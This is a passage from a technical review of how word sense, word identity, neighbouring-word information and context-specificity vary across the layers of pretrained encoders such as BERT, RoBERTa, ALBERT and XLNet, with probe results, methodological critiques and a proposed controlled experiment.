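The encoders come from four families. The six BERT models learned from 16 GB of text to restore masked words and to predict whether one passage follows another. The two RoBERTa models learned only the first task, from 160 GB of text. The four ALBERT models learned to restore masked words and to predict whether two passages are in the right order, and all the layers in each model share the same weights. The two XLNet models learned to predict the words of a text in a shuffled order, each from the words before it in that order, without masking.

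As in the ELMo test, the researchers built the average vector of each sense from SemCor. They tested the probe on words from MASC, an annotated collection of American English. They kept only sentences whose annotated senses all occur in SemCor. This left 14,645 test annotations and removed the need to fall back on the commonest sense. These are the F1 scores of four models with 24 layers each:

| Layer | BERT-large | XLNet-large | RoBERTa-large | ALBERT-XL |
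|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 51 | 53 | 54 |
| 1 | 58 | 57 | 57 | 65 |
| 4 | 65 | 68 | 67 | 69 |
| 8 | 69 | 73 | 73 | 71 |
| 12 | 71 | 72 | 74 | 71 |
| 15 | 72 | 71 | 75 | 70 |
| 20 | 73 | 72 | 74 | 69 |
| 23 | 75 | 72 | 74 | 69 |
| 24 | 72 | 68 | 71 | 64 |

Only BERT-large keeps improving in its upper half, with scores rising almost to the top layer. XLNet-large scores highest in layers 8 and 9, RoBERTa-large in the upper middle layers, and ALBERT-XL from layer 7 to layer 14, but none of these three has a clear peak. XLNet-large stays between 71 and 73 from layer 6 to layer 23, and the other two have plateaus just as level. With 14,645 test items, the sampling margin of a single score is about 0.7 points, so it matters little which layer of a plateau scores highest.

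All four curves drop by 3 to 5 points at the last layer. Above layer 8, no other step between adjacent layers changes a score by more than a point. The final layer is not the best in any of the 14 encoders.

None of the four models resembles the translation encoders in which layer 1 supplied nearly all of the gain. Layer 1 supplies 5 of the 22 points gained in BERT-large and 11 of the 17 in ALBERT-XL.

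The researchers also ran a harder version of the test, called matching, in which the probe compares the word with every sense in the inventory, not only the word's own. For "bank" in a sentence about a river, the senses of "shore" also compete. The table gives the best layer of each encoder for both versions. "Uncased" models ignore capital letters, and "whole-word" models were trained with all the pieces of a word masked together.

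| Encoder | Layers | Best layer, senses of one word | F1 | Best layer, all senses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, cased | 12 | 11 | 72.5 | 7 | 61.2 |
| BERT-base, uncased | 12 | 11 | 73.0 | 5 | 63.1 |
| BERT-large, cased | 24 | 23 | 74.7 | 11 | 63.8 |
| BERT-large, uncased | 24 | 23 | 72.9 | 11 | 64.3 |
| BERT-large, whole-word, cased | 24 | 23 | 73.0 | 11 | 62.1 |
| BERT-large, whole-word, uncased | 24 | 17 | 72.7 | 11 | 64.8 |
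| XLNet-base | 12 | 10 | 70.9 | 4 | 61.2 |
| XLNet-large | 24 | 8 | 72.7 | 7 | 63.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12 | 10 | 72.9 | 4 | 64.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 24 | 15 | 74.9 | 8 | 65.3 |
| ALBERT-base | 12 | 8 | 68.9 | 5 | 61.8 |
| ALBERT-large | 24 | 10 | 70.5 | 9 | 64.1 |
| ALBERT-XL | 24 | 12 | 71.4 | 7 | 64.5 |
| ALBERT-XXL | 12 | 7 | 73.8 | 4 | 65.8 |

Matching works best at a lower layer in every encoder. *LMMS Reloaded* attributes this to the lower layers holding more information about which word it is, which matching also needs. That information is not enough on its own, since layer 0 is still the worst for both versions of the task. In three of the four BERT-large models, a longer list of candidates moves the best layer from 23 to 11. The network is the same, so it cannot alone decide the shape of the curve.

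A second measurement broadly supports the result for the last layer. The researchers calculated silhouette scores for 20 ambiguous words with clearly different senses. These scores are high when a word's vectors lie close to others of the same sense and far from the nearest other sense. The middle layer scored higher than the final one in BERT-large (0.384 against 0.369), ALBERT-XXL (0.328 against 0.273) and XLNet-large (0.167 against 0.049), but the final layer scored higher in RoBERTa-large (0.210 against 0.180).

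### Two results for BERT

For the 12-layer BERT, *LMMS Reloaded* puts the best layer just below the top, while Coenen and colleagues reported that accuracy rose all the way to the top layer. In an earlier study, *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation*, Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues (2021) tested both sizes of BERT on the same 14,645 annotations. They agreed with Coenen and colleagues that the lower layers are less effective, but wrote that the best layers were distributed differently.

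Part of the confusion arises because Loureiro and colleagues cite the older result as evidence that the relation between depth and word sense is not monotonic. The older paper reports accuracy "monotonically increasing through the layers". They may have been thinking of a different plot in its appendix, which shows how much a trained probe changes the accuracy at each layer.

A real difference remains, though a small one. The two groups used the same kind of probe and learned the senses from the same corpus. They differed in the test set and in what they did about missing words. Coenen and colleagues used the standard test suite and chose the commonest sense whenever a word did not occur in SemCor. Suppose this rule decides a share $q$ of the test items and gets a fraction $m$ of them right. If the probe's accuracy on the other items is $a_l$ at layer $l$, the overall score is

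$$s_l = (1-q)\,a_l + q\,m$$

and the difference between two layers is

$$s_l - s_k = (1-q)(a_l - a_k)$$

The rule shrinks every difference between layers by the same factor, so it cannot turn a fall into a rise. With $q = 0.1$, a drop of 2 points becomes a drop of 1.8 points. Differences shrink in a similar way when SemCor contains the word but not the right sense, because the probe then fails at every layer.

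The choice of test set can have a larger effect. *LMMS Reloaded* also scores the last two layers on the standard suite of 7,253 items. In the cased BERT-large, the last layer trails by only 0.6 points on this suite, compared with 2 to 3 points on MASC. In the uncased BERT-base, layers 11 and 12 both score 73.5. In the cased version, they score 72.9 and 72.1, a difference within the sampling margin of about one point. If Coenen and colleagues used the uncased version, they could easily have found the last layer very slightly ahead.

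The MASC selection has its own bias towards short sentences, which offer less context. Loureiro and colleagues dropped any sentence with a sense missing from SemCor, which left 14,645 of 113,518 annotations. If each annotated word had a one-in-ten chance of having a missing sense, a sentence with five annotated words would survive 59% of the time and one with twenty only 12%. It is not known whether this bias lowers the last layer's score in particular.

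*LMMS Reloaded* also does not repeat the older test exactly on the standard suite, because it infers a vector for each missing sense by averaging the vectors of related senses. On this suite, XLNet-large scores 57.5 at layer 8 and 66.2 at the last layer, the reverse of the order on MASC. The inferred vectors are a likely cause, since an average over many senses can be fairly close to every word in a layer where all vectors point in similar directions. The finding that the last layer is never the best therefore holds for tests in which SemCor covers every sense, but on the standard suite the last layer beats the one below it in XLNet-base and ALBERT-base.

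For BERT, both results show a long rise through the layers until a single step at the top of the network, where they differ.

### How close the property is to the training target

In some networks, probe accuracy rises all the way to the last layer because the probe's task is the one the network was trained on. Alain and Bengio trained probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict the same 1,000 classes as the network. The probe's error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 88% after the third block of layers, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. It rose only once along the way, from 76% to 77%.

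Training rewards the network for making these classes linearly separable at the top, because the network's last step is a linear classifier. The training objective does not require separability in the lower layers, and Alain and Bengio call it a by-product there. They do not explain why it increases so regularly with depth. The result does not extend to properties that the network was never trained to predict.

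BERT's training target doesn't distinguish word senses, since the right answer for a masked "bank" is "bank" whether the text is about a river or a loan. A system that translates German into English has to render "Schlange" as either "snake" or "queue", so the sense is very nearly part of its target. This difference fits the translation encoders of Tang, Sennrich and Nivre, in which word-sense accuracy rose up to the top layer. It also fits Belinkov's autoencoder, which was trained to reproduce its input and whose semantic-tag scores fell above layer 1.

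The sense of "bank" can still help BERT predict other words, which would explain why BERT's curve rises for 23 layers. According to Voita and colleagues, a word's state in BERT, as in a next-word model, serves the output at its own position and, below the top layer, also informs other words. For example, knowing that "bank" is a financial one helps BERT restore a masked "loan" a few words later.

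On this account, a masked-word model should represent the sense well up to the second-to-last layer and may represent it less well in the last. The curves for BERT-large and RoBERTa-large have this shape. A translation encoder has no such final step, because the decoder reads the top states of all the words. The account explains the slow decline of ALBERT-XL less well, because that decline starts around layer 15, long before the state of "bank" stops being useful to other words.

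### Changing only the objective

Voita and colleagues trained their own translation, next-word and masked-word models, giving all three the same training data, six-layer architecture and starting weights. The findings held when they repeated the experiment with different starting weights, two language pairs and between 2.5 million and 38 million sentence pairs.

They first measured how well a linear map could turn one network's vectors into another's. Networks trained on different objectives differed much more than networks that differed only in their starting weights. The translation and masked-word models were closer to each other than either was to the next-word model.

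The training objective also affected how much the vectors changed from layer to layer. In the translation encoder, each layer changed them less than the one before. The changes did not shrink steadily in the other two models, which Voita and colleagues link to the additional need to form a prediction.

To see what the vectors contain, they took 1,000 occurrences of each of 100 words, found the nearest vectors to each occurrence, and checked what these neighbors had in common. In the masked-word model, the identity of the adjacent words mattered most at layer 2 and less above it. The word's supertag, a detailed label for the phrases it can combine with on either side, also became less important in the higher layers. In the next-word model, the part of the supertag about the preceding text became more important and then less so, while information about what comes next increased.

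This is good evidence that the objective changes what the layers hold. It is weaker evidence about word sense, which the study did not test. The models also differed somewhat in other ways. The next-word model cannot use later words, while the other two read the whole sentence. The masked-word model trained for a million steps, and the others trained until they stopped improving.

One of Voita and colleagues' own checks shows how easily such a side effect can look like an effect of the objective. Rare words had an extreme influence on other words in the lower layers of the translation and next-word models, but not in the masked-word model. They suspected that the masked-word model had learned not to rely on single words because some of its input words are replaced at random. When they retrained the other two models with a tenth of the input words replaced by random ones, the extreme influence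 disappeared, so the difference came from the damaged input and not from the task of restoring it.

Research on speech is consistent with their main result. *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) compares each layer of several speech encoders with the input to the first layer. Encoders with the same form of objective follow similar trends whatever their size or training data. In an untrained network, the vectors hardly change from layer to layer. One encoder has the same overall objective as a related model, but its last four layers were trained with a different loss, and its trend differs accordingly. However, these comparisons measure similarity to the input, not meaning.

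### Shared weights, data and chance

Among the text encoders, ALBERT is a useful test of the idea that the last layer specialises, because all its layers share the same weights. ALBERT-XL still drops by 5 points at the last layer, more than any of the three models with separate weights, so a drop there does not require weights specific to that layer. The states must already differ enough by layer 23 for the same computation to affect them differently.

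Sharing weights may also explain why all four ALBERT models do best near the middle, at 42% to 67% of their depth. This is only a guess, because ALBERT also differs from BERT in its second pretraining task, its data and how it splits words.

Training a model to predict masked words does not by itself determine which layer is best. RoBERTa-large and BERT-large share that task and have the same number of layers, but the best layer is 15 in RoBERTa-large and 23 in BERT-large. RoBERTa was trained on ten times as much text and without BERT's second task, next-sentence prediction, and either difference could explain the gap. The gap is also less important than it looks, because RoBERTa-large still scores 74 at layer 23.

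Differences between models in the same family are harder to attribute to the training objective. XLNet-base does best at layer 10 of 12 and XLNet-large at layer 8 of 24. The two whole-word BERT models differ in whether they keep capital letters, and their best layers are 23 and 17. *LMMS Reloaded* suggests that trivial details of a training run may cause such differences, much as random seeds affect BERT when it is trained further on a new task. This can't be tested with only one training run per model. The paper describes the cause as "elusive" and calls for controlled experiments, but warns that they may cost too much at this scale.

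In *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) applied the same probes to BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. They found linguistic information concentrated in earlier layers in XLNet and in deeper layers in ELECTRA. ELECTRA's training task is a plausible reason for its result. It learned to spot words that another network had replaced, so its top state has to show whether a word fits its context as well as which word it is. Fayyaz and colleagues attribute such differences to the training objective or the architecture, without separating the two.

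### More recent comparisons

Recent work on word senses still relies largely on BERT and its descendants, and it mostly finds the best layers near the top. *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words* (2024) compared human ratings of how related two uses of a word are with cosine distances in BETO, a Spanish BERT with 12 layers. The last layer did best, explaining 36% of the variance in the ratings. Layer 7 already explained 35%, so the curve rises and then levels off without a final drop.

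*In the LLM era, Word Sense Induction remains unsolved* (2026) tests whether a program can group the uses of a word by meaning without a list of senses. The best layer of the uncased BERT-base was 11 with one clustering method and 12 with another. For the uncased BERT-large, the best layers over all words were 20 and 21, but for adjectives alone they were 19 with the first method and 3 with the second. The choice of method can therefore greatly change which layer is best for a smaller group of words, even when it barely changes the result over all words.

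Training after the first stage can also reshape a curve. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026) examines encoders that were trained further to produce one vector per sentence. When the task was to find texts that express the same concept, the final layer, layer 12, did far better than layers 5 to 7. More training on matching concepts increased its lead and made the earlier layers worse. This fits Alain and Bengio's point, because the probed property is close to the training target and the loss applies to the final vectors. A curve for plain BERT is therefore a poor guide to a sentence encoder built from it.

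These results are hard to combine into a single ranking of objectives. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) criticizes studies in general for reporting different measurements, such as probe scores, the similarity of whole layers or the geometry of the vectors. It proposes extracting the vectors in the same way from every model and reporting several measurements on the same tasks.

### An experiment that isolates the objective

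Comparing BERT with a GPT-style model changes two things at once, the training task and the direction in which the model can read. One cannot simply let a next-word model read in both directions, because it would see the word it has to predict. But one can restrict a masked-word model to earlier words. Three kinds of network would then be enough:

| Network | Training task | Words it can use |
|---|---|---|
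| A | Restore masked words | Whole sentence |
| B | Restore masked words | Earlier words and the current position |
| C | Predict the next word | Earlier words and the current position |

Comparing A with B would show the effect of reading direction, and comparing B with C would show the effect of the task. All three networks would need the same text in the same order, the same word pieces, the same network size and the same number of training steps. Each should be trained from several sets of starting weights. The same share of input words should also be replaced in all three, given what Voita and colleagues found about damaged input. Masked-word training normally scores only about 15% of positions, so network C should be scored on the same share.

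The researchers would then run the *LMMS Reloaded* probe on every layer, using test words whose clues come earlier in the sentence so that B and C are not at a disadvantage. If the task determines the shape of the curve, the curves for B and C should differ more than those of networks that differ only in their starting weights. The account based on the two roles of a state predicts a drop at the last layer in all three networks. The researchers could also add a fourth network alongside A, a translation encoder that reads the whole sentence, for which the account predicts no drop.

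*Seq vs Seq* (2025) introduced pairs of encoders and decoders trained with the same recipe and released everything, including the order of the training data. According to *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026), the models have up to a billion parameters and saw up to 1.7 trillion word pieces. Probing their layers would take very little work and would allow a comparison in which data and recipe are the same, though the two models in each pair still differ in both task and reading direction.

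The suite also includes models that were trained further on the opposite objective after their main training. This did not close the gap between encoders and decoders on ordinary tasks, even after 50 billion more word pieces. Probing these models before and after the switch would show whether the new objective had at least changed the top layers. The full design could start with six-layer networks like those of Voita and colleagues, which would take little compute.

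## Whether context, word identity and word sense follow the same curve

Three networks that differed only in their training task would still produce several curves each, because "word meaning" and "context" can refer to different properties of a vector. Researchers have measured at least five. The table shows what each one means for "banks" in "The banks flooded after the storm":

| Property | What to look for in the vector for "banks" |
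|---|---|
| Token identity | The exact word, "banks" |
| Lexeme | The word behind the inflected form, "bank" |
| Sense in context | The meaning in this sentence, the edges of a river |
| Neighbour information | That the next word is "flooded", or that it is a past-tense verb |
| Context-specificity | How much the vector differs from those for "banks" in other sentences |

The embedding layer identifies the token perfectly but reveals nothing about this particular sentence, so the properties already come apart at layer 0.

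### The word itself becomes harder to read

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, on texts in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. At every layer, they trained one linear probe to predict a word's lexeme, such as "walk" for "walked", and another to predict its inflection, such as plural or past tense.

In English, lexeme accuracy starts between 0.8 and 1.0 and falls with depth in every group of models. It falls most steeply in the encoder-only models, BERT and DeBERTa, more gradually in small decoders, and least in decoders with more than 5 billion parameters. Inflection accuracy stays near 0.9 to 1.0 throughout. Averaged across models, lexeme accuracy drops from 0.95 to 0.25 in Turkish but is still 0.6 to 0.8 in the later layers in Russian and Chinese.

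Selectivity for lexemes is close to zero at every depth, which means that probes learn random labels, one per word form, about as well as they learn the real lexemes. If accuracy on lexemes falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while selectivity stays at zero, accuracy on the random labels must fall from 0.9 to 0.6 too. The lexeme curve therefore describes token identity, or how well a probe can tell which word form stood at a position, and shows little about whether the vectors for "walk" and "walked" have anything in common.

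A selectivity of zero does not show that forms of the same lexeme have nothing in common. A probe trained on "walked" can predict its lexeme by memorising the form, so any resemblance to "walk" gives it no advantage. A fairer test would use only word forms missing from the training data. No probe could predict random labels for those forms better than chance, so an above-chance score on the real lexemes would have to come from a resemblance between forms.

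Inflection probes have a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6, which is much better evidence that words with the same grammatical form resemble one another. But Li and Subramani point out that a lexeme probe has far more classes and makes most of its errors on rare words. The difficulty of the task may therefore explain part of the contrast between the two curves.

They also probed two decoders, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, at several stages of training. Accuracy at identifying the lexeme was highest in the earlier stages and tended to decline afterwards. This suggests that word identity is lost at least partly because of training, not depth alone.

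### What attention adds and what the layer keeps

Word identity lasts as long as it does partly because each step in a Transformer layer adds its output to its input. When Li and Subramani probed the middle layers, lexeme accuracy was about 0.2 to 0.4 for the outputs of the attention heads alone, compared with 0.6 to 0.9 for the full hidden state.

Vijayakumar and colleagues measured a similar split inside BERT's layers. They compared an ambiguous word's vectors in two sentences that used it in different senses. The average cosine similarity was 0.63 for the self-attention output, 0.73 inside the feed-forward network and 0.86 for the whole layer's output. The self-attention output had a cosine similarity of only 0.008 with the word's layer-0 embedding, compared with 0.52 for the layer's output.

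A cosine near zero does not prove that information about the word has been lost, because a layer that rotated every vector by 90 degrees would give the same result and keep all words distinguishable. Li and Subramani's probes could learn to undo such a rotation, so their low scores are better evidence that attention outputs contain less information about the word itself.

If more context-specific vectors made a word's sense easier to identify, sense probes should do best on the attention outputs. Probes on these outputs had no clear advantage on the longer sentences in Vijayakumar and colleagues' data, though uneven sense frequencies may have hidden a difference.

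### Neighbouring words are easiest to read in the lower layers

Similar probes can look for the words around a position. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained small probes to name the word at a fixed distance from the one whose vector they received. The probes had to choose among 8,282 words after about 43,000 training examples. These are their accuracies in per cent, with the scores for two and three words away averaged over both directions:

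| Word to name | ELMo, layer 0 | ELMo, layer 1 | ELMo, layer 2 | BERT, best layer | Which BERT layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word itself | 85.0 | 81.5 | 72.9 | 84.8 | 0 |
| Previous word | 11.3 | 43.9 | 34.9 | 51.2 | 2 |
| Next word | 12.1 | 43.7 | 33.7 | 62.3 | 3 |
| Two words away | 7.6 | 21.5 | 15.9 | 24.2 | 6 |
| Three words away | 5.6 | 12.8 | 10.1 | 14.7 | 4 or 5 |

The probes get a few neighbours right even at layer 0, because many words have typical companions.

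In both ELMo and BERT, the layers that best preserve the exact wording of the context are lower than those that best capture word sense. From ELMo's first layer to its second, accuracy at identifying adjacent words drops by 9 to 10 points, while the word sense disambiguation score rises by 1.6. In the 12-layer BERT, neighbouring words are easiest to identify from layers 2 to 6, whereas *LMMS Reloaded* found layer 11 best for sense.

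Kunz and Kuhlmann warn, based on their result, that a probe that succeeds at a linguistic task may simply be identifying the neighbouring words from the vector and learning the task from those. A sense probe could do the same by detecting "river" in the vector for "bank".

If a sense probe only read the neighbouring words, its curve should peak at the layer where those words are easiest to recover, and BERT's does not. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out. Clues to a word's sense are often more than three words away, and information from distant words may arrive in later layers. The test for neighbouring words is also strict, because predicting "rivers" instead of "river" counts as an error even though either word would identify the sense of "bank".

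### Broader facts about the neighbours

In *Spying on your neighbors*, Klafka and Ettinger (2020) tested for less exact information about the context. They generated five-word sentences such as "The lawyer questioned the judge". A probe had to predict a property of one word from the vector of another, for example whether the subject was singular or plural, male or female, or animate or inanimate. They balanced the sentences so that context-free GloVe vectors scored at chance, except when the probe read the vector of the word that had the property. Above-chance accuracy from any other word's vector therefore had to come from context.

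Probes could read most properties from most words, but the networks differed in which properties they spread through the sentence. In BERT, every word strongly indicated the subject's number, but only the subject's own vector reliably indicated its gender. Accuracy for gender was about 75% from the other words. In ELMo, the verb and the object indicated the subject's gender well. In GPT, an early decoder, words after the subject indicated all three of its properties almost perfectly, while words before it indicated none.

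GPT's vector for the subject revealed less about whether the subject was animate than its vectors for later words did. Its vector for the object noun held more information about the subject than about the object. This fits the view that a decoder's top-layer vector no longer mainly represents the word at its own position.

The study reports results only for the top layers, so it cannot show how these properties change with depth, though Klafka and Ettinger checked the layers just below and found the same overall patterns. Together with Kunz and Kuhlmann's curves, their results suggest that BERT's upper layers still hold general facts about neighbouring words after the exact words have become harder to recover.

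Klafka and Ettinger similarly infer that vectors encode general features more strongly than word identity, because a probe that had to pick the subject out of 30 nouns did far better than chance but far from perfectly. Accuracy alone can't establish this, because identifying one of 30 nouns involves more information than answering a yes-or-no question about a feature. A perfect answer to a balanced yes-or-no question provides 1 bit, while a probe that picks the right noun only half the time, with its errors spread evenly, provides about 1.5 bits.

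### How much a word's vector changes between sentences

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured context-specificity without asking what the context was. Suppose a word $w$ occurs in $n$ sentences, and $x_j$ is its vector at layer $l$ in sentence $j$. Its self-similarity is the average cosine over all pairs of different sentences:

$$\text{SelfSim}_l(w) = \frac{1}{n^2-n}\sum_{j}\sum_{k \neq j}\cos(x_j, x_k)$$

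If the layer ignores context, the value is 1. Because of anisotropy, even unrelated words can have a high cosine, so Ethayarajh subtracts the average cosine between randomly chosen words at the same layer:

$$\text{SelfSim}^*_l(w) = \text{SelfSim}_l(w) - \text{Baseline}_l$$

Corrected self-similarity falls with depth in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, and is close to zero in GPT-2's last layer. Ethayarajh concludes that higher layers produce more context-specific vectors. *Text Rendering Strategies for Pixel Language Models* (2023) also finds lower self-similarity in the upper layers of models that process text as images.

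The networks differ in how similar the vectors of words in the same sentence are. In ELMo, these vectors become more alike in the second layer. In BERT, they mostly move apart with depth but stay more alike than those of random words. In GPT-2, they are hardly more alike than those of random words. A word's vector can therefore depend heavily on its context without becoming a general summary of the sentence.

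The result for GPT-2 depends heavily on the correction. Since a cosine cannot exceed 1, the corrected value cannot exceed $1 - \text{Baseline}_l$. GPT-2's baseline is about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer, so the corrected value there cannot be much above zero, however similar a word's vectors are.

Last-layer figures from Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Lost in Context?*, show how much this can matter. For uses of the same word in the same sense, the average cosine was 0.99 in GPT-2 and 0.67 in BERT. For random words, it was 0.97 and 0.47. Subtraction leaves 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.20 for BERT, which makes GPT-2's vectors look far more context-specific. But the largest differences possible were 0.03 and 0.53. As shares of those, the results are about 0.67 and 0.38, and the order is reversed. (Rounding alone could put GPT-2's share anywhere from 0.4 to 0.86, still above BERT's.)

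Ethayarajh also reports that, after a similar correction, a single fixed vector per word explains on average less than 5% of the variance in that word's vectors, and concludes that the networks do not simply choose from a finite set of sense vectors. Before the correction, the figure for GPT-2 is about 30%, which is hard to reconcile with its cosines. For vectors of equal length, some single direction always accounts for a share of their total squared length at least as large as their average cosine, and even random words in GPT-2 have an average cosine of 0.6. The calculation probably removed each word's mean vector first. A fixed vector could supply that mean, so the 5% does not measure how much of the word's identity remains.

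### Why more context-specific need not mean better at sense

Self-similarity measures how much a word's vectors vary across contexts, whatever the reason, so a layer whose vectors vary more is not necessarily better at distinguishing senses.

Suppose one layer represents "bank" as $(1, 0.5, 0)$ when it means a river bank and $(1, -0.5, 0)$ when it means a financial one. Another layer represents it as $(1, 0, 0.5)$ in past-tense sentences and $(1, 0, -0.5)$ in present-tense ones, regardless of sense. If both senses are equally common, and so are both tenses within each sense, the average cosine between uses of "bank" is 0.8 in both layers, even though only the first layer separates the senses.

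Real networks show the same problem. Ethayarajh found that "the", "and", "of" and "to" are among the most context-specific words at every layer, and attributed this to the variety of contexts they appear in, not to ambiguity. "The" and "and" are the clearest examples, since prepositions like "of" have several roles that a probe could look for. When Scott and colleagues reordered sentences as a control, the vector for "cat" changed although the word's meaning did not.

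*Let's Play Mono-Poly* (Garí Soler and Apidianaki, 2021) separated the effect of a word's sense from the effect of other changes in context. The study used 418 English words with one sense and 418 with several, with ten sentences for each single-sense word. Each ambiguous word had three sets of ten sentences: one where the word always had the same sense, one drawn at random, and one with the senses as balanced as possible.

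Self-similarity in BERT was highest for the single-sense words, followed by the ambiguous words in the single-sense sets, then the random sets, then the balanced sets. A word's vectors therefore vary more when its sense varies. But ambiguous words had lower self-similarity than single-sense words even when their sense stayed the same. Garí Soler and Apidianaki take this difference as a sign that BERT has learned which words are ambiguous. The difference also means that part of the variation in an ambiguous word's vectors does not come from the sense used in the sentence.

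Self-similarity in BERT, measured with raw cosines, falls through the earlier layers and then peaks at layer 11, where *LMMS Reloaded* got its best sense scores. The best layer for sense is therefore one where a word's vectors are unusually alike for that part of the network.

Garí Soler and Apidianaki explain the peak using Voita and colleagues' account, in which a masked-word model first takes in context and then reconstructs the word. Anisotropy could also explain the peak, because Ethayarajh found that the vectors of random words are much more similar in BERT's second-to-last layer than in its last. Under either explanation, raw self-similarity is not a good guide to word sense.

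### First words and thresholds

A word's position can also affect its vector independently of its meaning. Wang and Zhang found that the first words of different sentences have unusually similar vectors in most of the models they tested. They ran the Word-in-Context test on the cased 12-layer BERT, answering "same meaning" whenever the cosine between the target word's two vectors exceeded a threshold. At the last layer, accuracy was 67.9% for most pairs, but only 53.5% when the target word came first in both sentences. Putting the sentences in quotation marks raised accuracy for those pairs to 61.9%.

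This effect can also change the slope of a layer curve. Adding "She said :" before each sentence lowered overall accuracy by 0.3 points at layer 1 but raised it by 1.2 points at layer 12.

Without any added text, Word-in-Context accuracy rises from 63.5% at layer 1 to 65.9% at layer 5, drops to 64.5% at layer 11 and rises to 66.9% at layer 12. For the same version of BERT, layer 11 was the best for choosing among a word's senses. These results may conflict because the two tests use cosines differently. A nearest-neighbour probe compares the candidate senses of one word, so it does not matter if all of that word's cosines are high. The Word-in-Context test applies a single cosine threshold to all words, including those whose vectors hardly vary and those at the start of a sentence.

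### Measuring sense apart from other changes

A measure of sense should compare the distance between senses with the ordinary variation within a sense. The *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* describes software that does this with silhouette scores at every layer. For one use $i$ of a word, the score is

$$s(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max(a(i),b(i))}$$

where $a(i)$ is its average cosine distance to other uses in the same group and $b(i)$ is its average distance to uses in the other group. In the example with "bank", grouping by sense gives $a = 0$ and $b = 0.4$ in the first layer, so the score is 1. In the second, both distances are 0.2 and the score is 0. Self-similarity was 0.8 in both.

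The toolkit uses the subject area of a Wikipedia article as a stand-in for word sense, so it does not need sense labels. It tests words such as "current", which has different meanings in articles on physics, economics and geography. It compares two areas at a time because the usual silhouette score uses only the nearest other group, so adding a third group changes the score. The score should be near zero at layer 0, which provides a check on the setup.

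If the areas separate in higher layers, context must be causing the separation, though not necessarily through word sense. The vector for "increase" might also differ between physics and economics articles because the topics differ. Running the toolkit on words that mean the same in both areas would show how much of the separation comes from topic alone. The manual includes no results, so it cannot yet settle any dispute about layers.

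*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* instead compares the influence of word identity and sense on a single scale. The researchers took 407 ambiguous words and measured how similar the activity inside the feed-forward networks was for four kinds of sentence pair. The target words could be the same or different, and so could their senses. Let $F$ be the similarity gained from sharing a word and $S$ the similarity gained from sharing a sense. If the two simply add up, the paper's ratio becomes

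$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{F-S}{F+S}$$

In GPT-2, the ratio falls from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth, which means that sharing a word adds about 6.7 times as much similarity as sharing a sense at the start and about 1.8 times as much at the end. The ratio falls more steeply in BERT and ELECTRA but stays above zero at every layer of every model tested, so word identity remains the stronger influence even as its lead shrinks.

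We cannot tell from the ratio alone whether identity is fading, sense is becoming clearer, or both. The assumption that the two effects are additive is also less safe for some models than for others. The paper reports departures from additivity of less than 0.04 in every model, but in Llama-2-70B the whole range, $F+S$, is only about 0.09.

### The disagreements that remain

Some published results seem to conflict only because they use one name for different properties. Li and Subramani found that information about words fades with depth, while Coenen and colleagues found that information about word sense grows. Both can be true of BERT, where Kunz and Kuhlmann's accuracy at identifying the word itself falls steadily until layer 11, while sense scores rise until about the same layer. Similarly, context is strongest in the lower layers if "context" means the exact neighbouring words, but near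 the top, at least in BERT and ELMo, if it means context-specificity.

Results also differ when the property is the same. The best layer for word sense differs between BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, and between Llama 2 and GPT-2. For token identity, Li and Subramani's averages fall with depth, while Rizwan and colleagues found a low point near the middle of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, followed by a partial recovery. The two studies used different probes and different vectors. Li and Subramani took only the last piece of each word, while Rizwan and colleagues tested every piece.

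## How the word's vector is extracted

Before training a probe, researchers choose which word pieces to read, what text surrounds the word, which position to read, whether to average over many sentences, and whether to correct for anisotropy. Any of these choices can change which layer scores highest, as the input format did for Llama 2.

### Words in several pieces

How often a word is split into pieces depends on the language. In multilingual BERT, a version trained on more than a hundred languages, about 14% of English words and 67% of Finnish words are split. *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference* (Ács, Kádár and Kornai, 2021) compared nine ways of turning the pieces' vectors into one. For the grammatical case of Finnish nouns, a probe on layer 6 scored 33.0% with the first piece and 90.7% with the last, as expected, since Finnish marks case at the end of the word. For recognising names,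 the choice mattered little except in the lowest layers.

The accuracy gap between probing a word's first piece and its last is widest in the lower layers, where probes on the last piece were up to eight times as accurate on Finnish case. The gap shrinks in higher layers, presumably because attention passes information between the pieces. Accuracy therefore rises more steeply across layers when probes use the first piece than when they use the last, even with the same network and sentences.

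Averaging the pieces is a common compromise, but it can make grammatical features harder to recover. *Tokenization and Morphology in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) reports that in mT5, a multilingual Transformer, accuracy on these features is 82.6% with the last piece and 75.3% with the average. Averaging can work better for general meaning. In *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings*, Bommasani, Davis and Cardie (2020) got the best match with human ratings of word similarity by averaging.

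Averaging a word's pieces is also a problem in a decoder, because an early piece cannot draw on later ones. If a word has three pieces, averaging gives two thirds of the weight to states that the model computed before it processed the last piece.

In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced how Llama 2 joins the pieces of a split word. They split English words that the model normally reads whole, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". They then compared the state at the last piece, near the top of the network, with the state for the intact word. The cosine similarity was 0.91 for "poor" but only 0.48 for "error", split into "err" and "or".

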